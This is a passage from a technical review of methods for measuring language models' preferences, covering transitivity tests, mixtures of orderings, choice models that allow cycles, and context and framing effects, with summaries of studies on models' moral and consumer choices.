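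His first experiment had eight subjects, and he concluded that some of them violated weak transitivity even after allowing for sampling error (*Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, 2023). Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and added 18 people who chose on a computer between gambles with updated prizes. They argued that a claim of intransitivity needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, and that clear evidence of it in individuals was still lacking. Their main point was that a person may switch from one transitive ordering to another within a minute, which can look like a cycle when their choices are added together.

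A language model could plausibly follow Tversky's mechanism, in which a respondent compares options one dimension at a time. In an invented example, harm A injures 10 people deliberately, B injures 14 through recklessness and C injures 18 by accident. A respondent calls the harm with more injuries worse, but if the difference is fewer than five, it calls the more intentional harm worse. It will then call A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A. It gives the same answers every time, so repeating the questions won't remove the cycle.

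Correlated noise has a milder effect. In the previous section's example, "eleven people recover" beats "ten people recover" 99 per cent of the time. If ten recoveries beat some third outcome 60 per cent of the time, eleven might beat it 63 per cent of the time. That is 36 percentage points below what strong transitivity requires, but there is no cycle. Normally distributed noise cannot produce a cycle, however correlated it is, because one item beats another more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher.

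Other kinds of noise can produce cycles, even without correlation. Suppose A's utility is 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The three utilities have an order on every draw, so the respondent is switching between transitive orderings. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility models in general predict the same choice rates as mixtures of orderings, as *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) recounts.

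The Marquis de Condorcet described the classic mixture in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of draws. Suppose a respondent follows each of three orderings a third of the time:

| Ordering followed | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A | B | A |
| B, then C, then A | B | B | C |
| C, then A, then B | A | C | C |

Pooled answers can form a cycle even when the respondent has a transitive ordering at every moment. If the respondent switches between the orderings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, using each equally often, then A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A two-thirds of the time.

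Two-thirds is also the limit. Any one ordering can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so for every mixture

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

If all three rates were 90 per cent, the total would be 2.7, and no mixture of orderings could explain it. A respondent that compares one dimension at a time has no such limit. The rates in a triple can therefore rule out some explanations, provided they are estimated precisely enough:

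| True rates in a triple | One scale, same noise for all items | One scale, unequal or correlated normal noise | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break only the strong condition | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Break the moderate condition | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible if the sum is at most 2 |
| Form a cycle | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible if the sum is at most 2 |
| Sum to more than 2 around the loop | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

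### Several orderings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues argue that language models are mixtures of this kind. They tested seven models, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. In the two factual tasks, the models chose which of two US cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment, and differed in traits such as age, sex, profession and whether they were crossing legally.

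The researchers first tested for a single scale. They sorted the 50 items of each task by average win rate and went through every triple in that order. Whenever the first item beat the third less often than strong transitivity requires, they recorded the shortfall, and then they averaged over all triples. To see how large the average would be by chance, they fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it and compared the shortfalls. (This relies on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together.)

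The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. Averaging over prompts or orders could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and the excess remained. Its size varied widely. It was about 9 percentage points per triple for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

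They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For each answer, the language model first picks ordering *k* with probability π*ₖ*, and then either flips a coin or follows that ordering's utilities:

P(X beats Y) = Σ π*ₖ* [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) σ(*u*_X*ₖ* − *u*_Y*ₖ*)].

The mixture could have up to five orderings. Chawla and colleagues summarise it with an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 2 for an even split between two orderings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

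| Respondent | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
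| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark four fits that didn't converge properly.

In the human result, which is the easiest to interpret, one ordering accounted for 59 per cent of people's comparisons and ranked children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. A second, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors, executives and law-abiding pedestrians instead. Chawla and colleagues don't interpret the third, with 15 per cent. Because the votes came from many people, the orderings may belong to different groups, as in Borg's study of offences.

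Gemma 4 31B had only one ordering, which correlated 0.68 with the largest human ordering. Gemma 3 12B had about two, and neither resembled a human ordering. Under one of them, the model spared pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers. A single averaged ranking can hide such differences. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models with similar overall rankings whose separate orderings disagreed, and pairs with different overall rankings that shared an ordering.

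To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry scale, with or without coin flips. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

### What the mixture does and doesn't explain

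Better prediction shows that one Bradley-Terry scale is too simple, but there are several reasons to doubt that the orderings are separate value systems.

The highest counts are the least certain. When the researchers simulated answers from known mixtures, their method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, especially for orderings with little weight. Three estimates in the table are between 4.4 and 4.9, close to the method's maximum of five. The method may also use extra orderings to fit irregularities that have some other cause, and researchers can't detect this by simulating answers from the mixture itself.

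Some violations appear where the mixture fit has only one ordering. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had an effective count of 1.00, yet its excess shortfall was nearly 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B also had a count of 1.00, with an excess of about 3 points. A single Bradley-Terry ordering always satisfies strong transitivity, so something other than a mixture must have caused these violations.

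Multiple orderings may also reflect confusion rather than several systems of value. OLMo's effective count was 4.86 for city populations, which are a matter of fact. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The researchers interpret multiple orderings on the Moral Machine as pluralism about values, but the statistics look the same in both cases. Distinguishing confusion from pluralism requires evidence from outside the choices, such as the models' written reasoning.

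Answers to separate pairs also contain little information about which orderings a model follows. Suppose a model splits 50–50 on all three pairs of A, B and C. It may be following the order A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, or splitting its answers between B, A, C and C, A, B in the same way, or choosing at random on each pair. All three would produce the same rates. With 50 items, the mixture's formula narrows the possibilities, but only if the formula is right. Asking for a full ranking of several items in one reply would give more direct evidence, because it would show which preferences occur together.

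### Is there a conflict with "Utility Engineering"?

Chawla and colleagues present their results as evidence against the kind of scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. They state that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is true of Thurstone's Case V, in which all items are equally noisy. But Mazeika and colleagues gave each item its own variance, and their version can easily violate strong stochastic transitivity.

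In one example, A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. The differences in means, divided by the standard deviations of the differences, are 1.41 for A against B, 0.20 for B against C and 0.40 for A against C. A beats B 92 per cent of the time, B beats C 58 per cent of the time, and A beats C 65 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 92 per cent of the time, so the result falls 27 points short, even though the ordering of the means was the same for every answer.

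Denver may be an example of this. It comes third on some occasions and 41st on others, so a scale with free variances could give it a very large variance and might handle it nearly as well as a mixture does. Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with scales on which every item is equally noisy, so their held-out test doesn't show whether the mixture would beat a scale with free variances. Two simple improvements would be to add Mazeika and colleagues' model to that comparison and to test for moderate transitivity, which a scale with free variances always satisfies.

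The two studies also used very different questions. Cycles were rare for the largest models in "Utility Engineering", but most pairs from its varied list were easy to decide. Chawla and colleagues asked smaller models about fifty pedestrians, who are much more alike than the items on that list. A model could have hardly any cycles on the first list and many violations of strong transitivity on the second, so the findings are compatible. Together they suggest that a single scale captures large differences in value much better than small ones.

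### Mixtures that come from averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture idea more directly and found little support for it. They took seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for others' physical wellbeing, and described a violation of each in one sentence. They made six sets of these violations, ranging from most to least severe. In one set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Five models judged which violation was morally worse in each of the 21 pairs in a set. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which made 12 tests per model and 60 in all.

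The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so sampling noise played no part. They compared each set of 21 probabilities with three standards:

| Standard | Tests passed, of 60 | GPT-5.2's passes, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering predicts the likelier answer in every pair | 36 | 10 |
| The same, with every answer at least 90 per cent likely | 8 | 6 |
| Some mixture of orderings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 | 5 |

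The last standard requires that some weighting of the 5,040 possible orderings of seven principles reproduce the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never met it.

This result counts against the idea that models draw a fresh ordering for each answer, but the test is strict. If a model has a 99 per cent probability of calling A worse than B, and the same probability of calling B worse than C, then a mixture of orderings requires it to call A worse than C with a probability of at least 98 per cent. A model that is nearly certain about most pairs and somewhat less certain about one will fail. The pass rates don't show how far the failures were from a mixture, so a model that narrowly fails counts the same as one with a strong cycle.

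Position bias was severe too. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set, swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the pattern of its failures. On one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm first with one order and second to last with the other.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of probabilities, four of the five models passed both the single-ordering and the mixture standards. Their rankings were also nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini was one of the four, although it had failed the mixture standard in every separate test. Averaging can turn sets that fail the mixture standard into one that passes, but it can't make passing sets fail, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

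This matters for Chawla and colleagues' orderings, which they fitted to answers pooled over four prompts and both orders. They repeated their transitivity test for each combination of prompt and order, but the orderings themselves could partly reflect differences between prompts. Fitting the mixture separately for each combination would show whether the same orderings appear again.

None of Wasson and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, and reasoning may well affect the results. Training seems to matter too. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, found that ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models mostly satisfied transitivity, and that only versions trained for chat or for following instructions violated it.

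### Reversals on a ladder

Ajayi and colleagues looked for a different kind of inconsistency. A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved A to A but prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle.

The researchers compared each of 100 seven-step value ladders with each of 30 fixed statements, which gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve consists of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. They call a curve strictly monotone if it has no dips. A softer measure is how closely the best curve without dips fits the seven rates, where 1 is a perfect fit. Another is the share of curves with a statistically significant trend along the ladder.

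Across 16 model configurations, 59.5 per cent of curves were strictly monotone on average. The average fit was 0.93, and 77 per cent of curves had a significant trend. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 show how much the measures can disagree:

| Model | Reasoning | Strictly monotone | Fit | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Off | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | On | 58.2% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
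| GPT-5.4 mini | Off | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | On | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity at every model size, and the middle-sized model scored highest with or without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale and that reasoning matters more. The second conclusion is less secure outside this model family, where reasoning added only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

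The strict measure is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose the true win rates at two neighbouring steps are 50 and 60 per cent. With 20 answers at each, the observed rate will fall from the first to the second about one time in five, and a curve has six chances to fail. Sampling noise was probably smaller than this because the researchers set the temperature to zero, but at that setting a position bias can cause similar errors. If a model picks the ladder's outcome in both orders at one step, then picks the same letter in both orders at the next, its win rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent.

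Flat curves cause the opposite problem. A model that always prefers the fixed statement has seven win rates of zero and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score for strict monotonicity, 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without a detectable one. For GPT-5.4, reasoning made significant trends rarer at every size, so part of the model's apparent gain in coherence may come from flatter curves. Reporting the size of the dips, and counting passes only among curves that change along the ladder, would be more informative.

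An additional test confirmed that the models responded to the improvements along each ladder, although they often failed to keep neighbouring steps in order when comparing them with another statement. The researchers predicted held-out choices from the step number and which fixed statement was used. On a measure where 50 per cent is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect, the predictions scored 91.8 per cent on average, compared with 66.4 per cent after the steps were shuffled.

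Failure rates varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models' curves were strictly monotone 68 per cent of the time for life and species, 40 per cent for religion and 38 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements about contested subjects in their training text. That is plausible, but the test used only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion, so the wording of a few ladders could explain the gap.

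### Choice models that allow cycles

If cycles survive all these checks, a researcher can fit a choice model that permits them. In the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016 to predict the results of games and other contests, each item has an overall strength γ and two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. The log odds that A beats B are

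blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A + γ_A − γ_B,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. An item can do well against one opponent and badly against another of the same overall strength, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a closely related general preference model in 2024, for training language models on human feedback. In its simplest form, each item is a point in a plane, and the log odds that A beats B are

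*x*_A *y*_B − *y*_A *x*_B.

If *y* is 1 for every item, the log odds that A beats B become *x*_A − *x*_B, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the items instead lie around a circle, the log odds equal the product of their distances from the centre times the sine of the angle from A to B. For three items spaced 120 degrees apart, each 0.894 from the centre, the log odds of each beating the next are 0.693, so each beats the next two-thirds of the time, the same rates as Condorcet's. The same answers can come from three transitive orderings or from one intransitive rule, so a good fit for either model doesn't rule out the other.

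HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, measures how much of the data is cyclic. It splits the log odds for each pair into a part that comes from differences on a single scale and a cyclic part. For the earlier triple with rates of 75, 75 and 60 per cent, the observed log odds are 1.10 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for A over C. The best-fitting scale gives 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. The remainder is a cycle that favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 0.60 each, and it accounts for about two-fifths of the total squared log odds.

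That triple contains no cycle, so a large cyclic part means only that the differences don't add up. Unequal variances or sampling noise can also cause this. Like raw cycle counts, the cyclic part needs to be compared with answers simulated from a single scale.

The additional numbers in these models don't each represent a consideration behind a language model's choices. Rotating all the points in the plane changes every *x* and *y* without changing any prediction, so neither axis has a meaning of its own. The extra numbers can show which items win or lose in ways that their overall strength doesn't predict. In the example of the three harms, they would place A, B and C around a circle, but a researcher couldn't tell from the fit that injuries or intent were involved. To find that out, the researcher has to examine how the items in the loop differ, and then write new items that vary one difference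 at a time.

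## Testing whether other options and framing change the answer

A scale can pass every test for cycles and still fail because of context effects. A context effect occurs when the odds of a model calling one harm worse than another depend on which other harms are listed, or on how the question describes the choice.

### When a third option matters

Luce's formula implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option leaves the relative odds of choosing the existing ones unchanged. Researchers who ask only about pairs don't need this rule, because no third option is present. They do rely on it if they fit a Bradley-Terry scale to the pairs and use it to predict choices from larger sets. Researchers who use best-worst sets rely on it whenever they combine answers from different sets into one scale.

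Suppose a model calls a poisoned stream worse than a friend reading a private diary half the time. A researcher then adds a near-copy of the first harm:

| Harm | In a pair | In a set of three, if the rule holds | In a set of three, if the copies substitute for each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend reads a private diary | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| A factory poisons a stream | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| A factory contaminates a river | – | 33% | 25% |

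Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. A commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus has no reason to drive less when blue buses appear. Substitution breaks the rule because it changes the odds of choosing the diary over the stream from 1:1 to 2:1. But a model that first decides whether pollution or betrayal is worse can sensibly answer this way.

Psychologists have found three context effects of this kind in people, and each would distort best-worst scores differently.

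In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. Tversky showed this in 1972 with choices between gambles and between college applicants. The effect can also distort best-worst scores. Suppose a set contains the three harms above and a dented car, which the model always picks as least serious. If the two pollution harms split their share of the picks for most serious, the diary scores 0.50 and the stream 0.25, although the model finds them equally serious when it compares them directly. The size of the distortion depends on how often similar items appear in the same set. In the balanced design for 100 items, an item shares one of its 33 sets with any given other item. In the best-worst survey of Schwartz's values described earlier, each value shared three of its six sets with any given other value.

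The attraction effect works in the opposite direction. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that people chose a product more often when the options included a decoy that was clearly inferior to that product but not to its rival. Among harms, "an accident injures 25 people" could be a decoy for "an accident injures 30 people", making the model more likely to pick the larger accident over a deliberate attack that injures 12. A list that includes several steps of the same value ladder contains many such decoys, which would inflate the scores of the upper steps.

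The compromise effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported in 1992 that people split evenly between cameras costing about $170 and $240. When a $470 camera was added, 57 per cent chose the $240 one. In a best-worst study, items with middling attributes would be the compromise in most of their sets and so score too high, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct the error.

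### Two portfolios and a bad third one

Buchanan and Foster tested the rule on their 12 models. They asked about two investment portfolios, then added a third that had a lower return and a higher risk than either. After correcting for position, they calculated *D*, the change in the log odds between the original two, and turned it into an index:

2 / (1 + exp(|*D*|)).

The index is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.5 if they change threefold. These five models show the range:

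| Model | Transitivity | Independence index | Change in odds that would give this index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5-fold |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3-fold |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 6-fold |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15-fold |

All 12 models favoured any portfolio that was better on both counts, and 11 scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. But adding an option that nobody should want still changed the odds between the other two, often by a lot.

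This failure is less closely linked to position bias than Buchanan and Foster suggest. Some of the models with the strongest position bias also had the lowest independence scores, but across the 12 models, the independence index correlates only about 0.24 with their index for treating identical portfolios alike. For the seven open-weight models, decisiveness is a much better predictor. The more steeply a model's log odds respond to a given difference in value, the lower its independence index, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, is decisive and still scores well. Part of the relationship between decisiveness and independence is built into the index, because multiplying all of a model's log odds by four also multiplies *D* by four. When the researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in the target for this steepness, set at 1, 2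 and 4, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

A low index therefore needn't mean that the model's usual choice changes. If it chooses a portfolio 99.9 per cent of the time and the odds fall fivefold, it still chooses that portfolio 99.5 per cent of the time. The items stay in the same order but the distances between them change, which is a problem mainly for exchange rates.

The numbers from this experiment probably don't carry over to harms. Each portfolio consists of two figures, and anyone who dislikes risk can see which options are inferior. Harms differ in many ways that a question leaves unstated, so they are harder to rank consistently, and the near-perfect transitivity is likely to be a best case. A third harm is also harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because it may reasonably change the answer by raising a consideration the model had missed. The numbers also come from models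 that answered with a single token, without reasoning. The procedure does carry over, as does the warning that a model's answers can be transitive even when its odds of choosing one option over another are unstable.

### Adding a paraphrase

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a larger test and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for every option in a list. Jev labeled texts, such as customers' questions to a bank. For each text, the researchers measured how adding a third label changed the log odds between the right label and the most popular wrong one. They subtracted the variation that appears when the same call is repeated.

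Even adding a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, typically shifted the log odds by 0.20 to 0.23. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52, which changes the odds by 50 to 70 per cent. The paraphrase left the right label's average probability almost unchanged (65.6 per cent before, 64.0 after), whereas Luce's formula predicts a fall to about 49. This is close to the 50/25/25 pattern, except that the paraphrase got only a third, rather than half, of the probability it shared with the original wording. Labels that merely resembled the wrong answer also took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts, and the researchers found no attraction effect. The shift in log odds grew with the length of the list, from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255 when the extra labels came from other subjects.

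These labels have right answers, and Jev isn't a chatbot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the size of the effect on values. One of its comparisons is closer to a study of values. The researchers gave the same lists to Qwen3.5 4B, a small language model that reads all the options in one prompt, and adding a single option typically moved its log odds by 0.70 to 1.10. But that was a base model without chat training, and the log odds of larger chat models may shift less.

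### More options in a moral dilemma

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave people and 15 language models 307 moral dilemmas, first with two options and then with two more: a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. The models chose one of the added options 41.0 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82.0 per cent when GPT-5 had. People chose them at similar rates in both cases (60.4 and 62.2 per cent). The human-written and GPT-5-written options were for different dilemmas, so the models' apparent preference for GPT-5's wording may partly reflect differences between the dilemmas.

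The independence rule concerns only the odds between the original two options, so a new option can be popular without breaking it. Testing the rule on these dilemmas would mean comparing those odds before and after the new options were added. Choi and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the values behind each choice. In dilemmas based on film plots, adding options lowered freedom's share of the values behind Claude Opus 4.5's choices by 7.5 percentage points and raised wisdom's by 8.4. A model that seems to put freedom first in two-option dilemmas may just dislike the only alternative. Any ranking of values from dilemmas therefore depends partly on which options the dilemmas include.

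### Changing the frame

A framing effect occurs when describing the same outcomes differently changes the answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report one of the largest. They described a vote in which people who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B. One prompt stressed that choosing A keeps "you" alive, and the other stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. Across 82 models from 11 families, with 20 trials each, the share choosing B rose from 4.3 per cent with the first prompt to 68.8 per cent with the second. It rose from 0 to 100 per cent in the Mistral family, but only from 25 to 35 per cent in the DeepSeek family.

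The two prompts have the same payoffs, except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie. But the best choice in this vote depends on what others will do, and wording that emphasizes that everyone can survive is a reason to expect more votes for B. So the models may have changed their forecast of the vote and not their values. The experiment also used only one pair of prompts, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

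For values, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use a more useful design, which presents each of 218 moral scenarios in two frames. In one scenario, the first question is whether to ask a friend to put an injured deer out of its misery, and the second is whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers according to the outcome should say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Eight models did so in 44 to 84 per cent of scenarios. Most of the inconsistent answers were "no" to both, which means not intervening in either case. These results overstate how inconsistent the models are on ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers kept only scenarios that divided a panel of simulated philosophers. On average, the models said "no" to both questions in about 30 per cent of the selected scenarios, compared with 17 per cent in random samples of all the valid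 ones.

Irrelevant text can also change a model's answers. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral choices. Unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 per cent less likely on average to take the moral option in clear-cut cases. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any passage at all, since the largest drop relative to a neutral passage was only a little over 10 per cent. Three of the four main models had only three or four billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 often showed no significant effect.

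*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested larger models with about 140,000 shopping questions. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between a standard and a premium version of a product. A cue presented the purchase either as a pleasure (a treat after a small reward, for example) or as a practical matter. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue. Larger models weren't reliably less affected, and letting four Qwen 3 models reason first didn't reduce the effect. Many of the cues describe what the buyer wants, though, so a good shopping assistant should respond to them. It is more worrying that earlier shopping problems also affected the answer to a neutral question. Models chose the premium version 49 per cent of the time after eight problems with practical cues, and 74 per cent of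 the time after eight with pleasure cues. In a study of harms that asks many questions in one conversation, earlier questions could affect later answers in the same way.

### Error around a value, or a value made by the question

These results could mean that the model has a stable value for each item and the context adds an error that a good design can remove. They could also mean that the model has no settled preference until the question makes some considerations more prominent than others.

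With two items that differ by Δ*x*ₖ on each attribute *k*, the readings correspond to different equations for the log odds in frame *f*:

stable value with error: *c*_f + Σ *w*ₖ Δ*x*ₖ

constructed preference: *c*_f + Σ *w*ₖ_f Δ*x*ₖ.

In the first equation, the frame adds the same amount *c*_f to every comparison, so averaging over frames would recover the weights. In the second, the frame also changes the weights, so it can move some comparisons a lot and others hardly at all. Averaging would then give a mix of weights that depends on which frames the researcher included.

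Adding options allows a sharper test, because in any random utility model, including one with correlated errors, a new option can never increase an existing option's share. The similarity effect is consistent with this rule, so it isn't evidence against stable values. But a decoy that raises an item's share above its level in the pair violates the rule, as does the rise in the camera's share from 50 to 57 per cent.

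| Test | Stable value with error | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a weaker version of A to a close pair | A's share stays the same or falls | A's share can rise |
| Put the same items in different sets | Near-copies split their share, but distant items keep their order | Distant items can change places |
| Change the frame | All log odds shift by the same amount | Some attributes gain or lose weight |

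*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence for stable values. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials and used ratings to estimate each model's position on each dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1. Estimates from equivalent rating questions typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. Yes-or-no questions were far less reliable. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, mostly because it favored the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias when the question was reversed, but a version with neutral labels revealed a strong preference for affirming whatever was asked (0.42). The decisions that models stated in free text had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. For these dilemmas, the form of the answer seems to add error to a fairly stable position. But Huang never changed the stories, so the experiment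 can't rule out that models construct their positions in response to the stories' content.

The shopping study suggests otherwise. Sun and colleagues found that cues moved the logits most when the model had been undecided, which a constant error wouldn't do. The cues also changed how much price and quality mattered, but only 26 per cent of model-cue combinations showed both changes that occur in people.

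Most likely, large differences in value survive most changes of context, while the order of closely valued outcomes and the exact size of differences depend on the question. Trhlik and colleagues' earlier result fits this, since the exchange rates between their outcomes changed from task to task but the order barely did.

### Running the tests

A decoy test on harms could use 20 pairs that the model splits almost evenly. The model would judge each pair alone, with a weaker version of A added, and with a weaker version of B added, with the order of the options rotated. Collecting 60 answers for each version of each pair takes 3,600 calls. If the decoys affect all pairs similarly, the change in A's pooled share has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a rise of 6 points would be hard to explain by chance. Comparing the two decoy versions also removes any general effect of having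 three options. Adding a third harm can also change how similar the model judges the other two to be.

Researchers can test whether the other options matter by fitting the best-worst scale separately to sets in which an item appears with a close neighbour and sets in which it doesn't. They can test framing by asking both "which is worse?" and "which is less bad?", and by writing action and omission versions of each harm. Labels also need to vary, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone altered models' answers. They reject earlier conclusions drawn from such tasks.

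### What the remedies cost

Asking only about pairs removes the other options but not the effect of framing, and it takes far more questions than best-worst sets. Asking about each item separately removes the second option too. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev one yes-or-no question per label, adding labels changed the scores by less than 0.02, but Jev's accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. For values, separate questions also bring back the ties and heaping that make ratings unattractive.

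Another remedy is to put the context into the choice model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write the utility of item *j* in a set as

*u*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ + Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*) + Σ *v*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) + …

The first sum adds the effect of each other item *k* on *j*, and the second adds the joint effect of each pair of other items. *v*ⱼ(*k*) is positive in an attraction effect, where *k* is a decoy that *j* beats, and negative in a similarity effect, where *k* closely resembles *j*. In a compromise effect, *v*ⱼ(*k*, *l*) is positive when *j* lies between two extremes, *k* and *l*. DeepHalo estimates these terms with a neural network whose depth limits how many items can interact.

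The number of terms grows quickly with the number of items. A model of 30 harms has 30 basic utilities, 870 effects of one item on another, and 12,180 joint effects of two items on a third. To recover the effects among just four soft drinks, Zhang and colleagues simulated 22,000 choices. The joint effects may not be worth estimating, at least for people's choices. On real data on commuting, shopping trips and hotel bookings, a model with only the effects of one item on another achieved 70 to 93 per cent of DeepHalo's improvement over a plain logit model. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models' choices between harms.

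The results are also harder to interpret. Answers about a pair depend only on the difference between *v*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ(*k*) and *v*ₖ + *v*ₖ(*j*), so no amount of data can separate an item's own value from the effect of the item it is compared with. A researcher can estimate how a third item changes the gap between two others, but not what either would be worth on its own. Describing items by their attributes reduces the number of terms. With five attributes, a simple linear version needs only 25 one-on-one effects however many harms are on the list, but the researcher has to know what the attributes are.

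## Mapping similarity with multidimensional scaling and ordinal embedding

Multidimensional scaling can be used to look for attributes that nobody has listed in advance. It places items as points in a space so that the distances between them match a respondent's judgments of how dissimilar the items are. If a few dimensions give a good match, they may be the considerations behind the judgments.

### From a table of distances to a map

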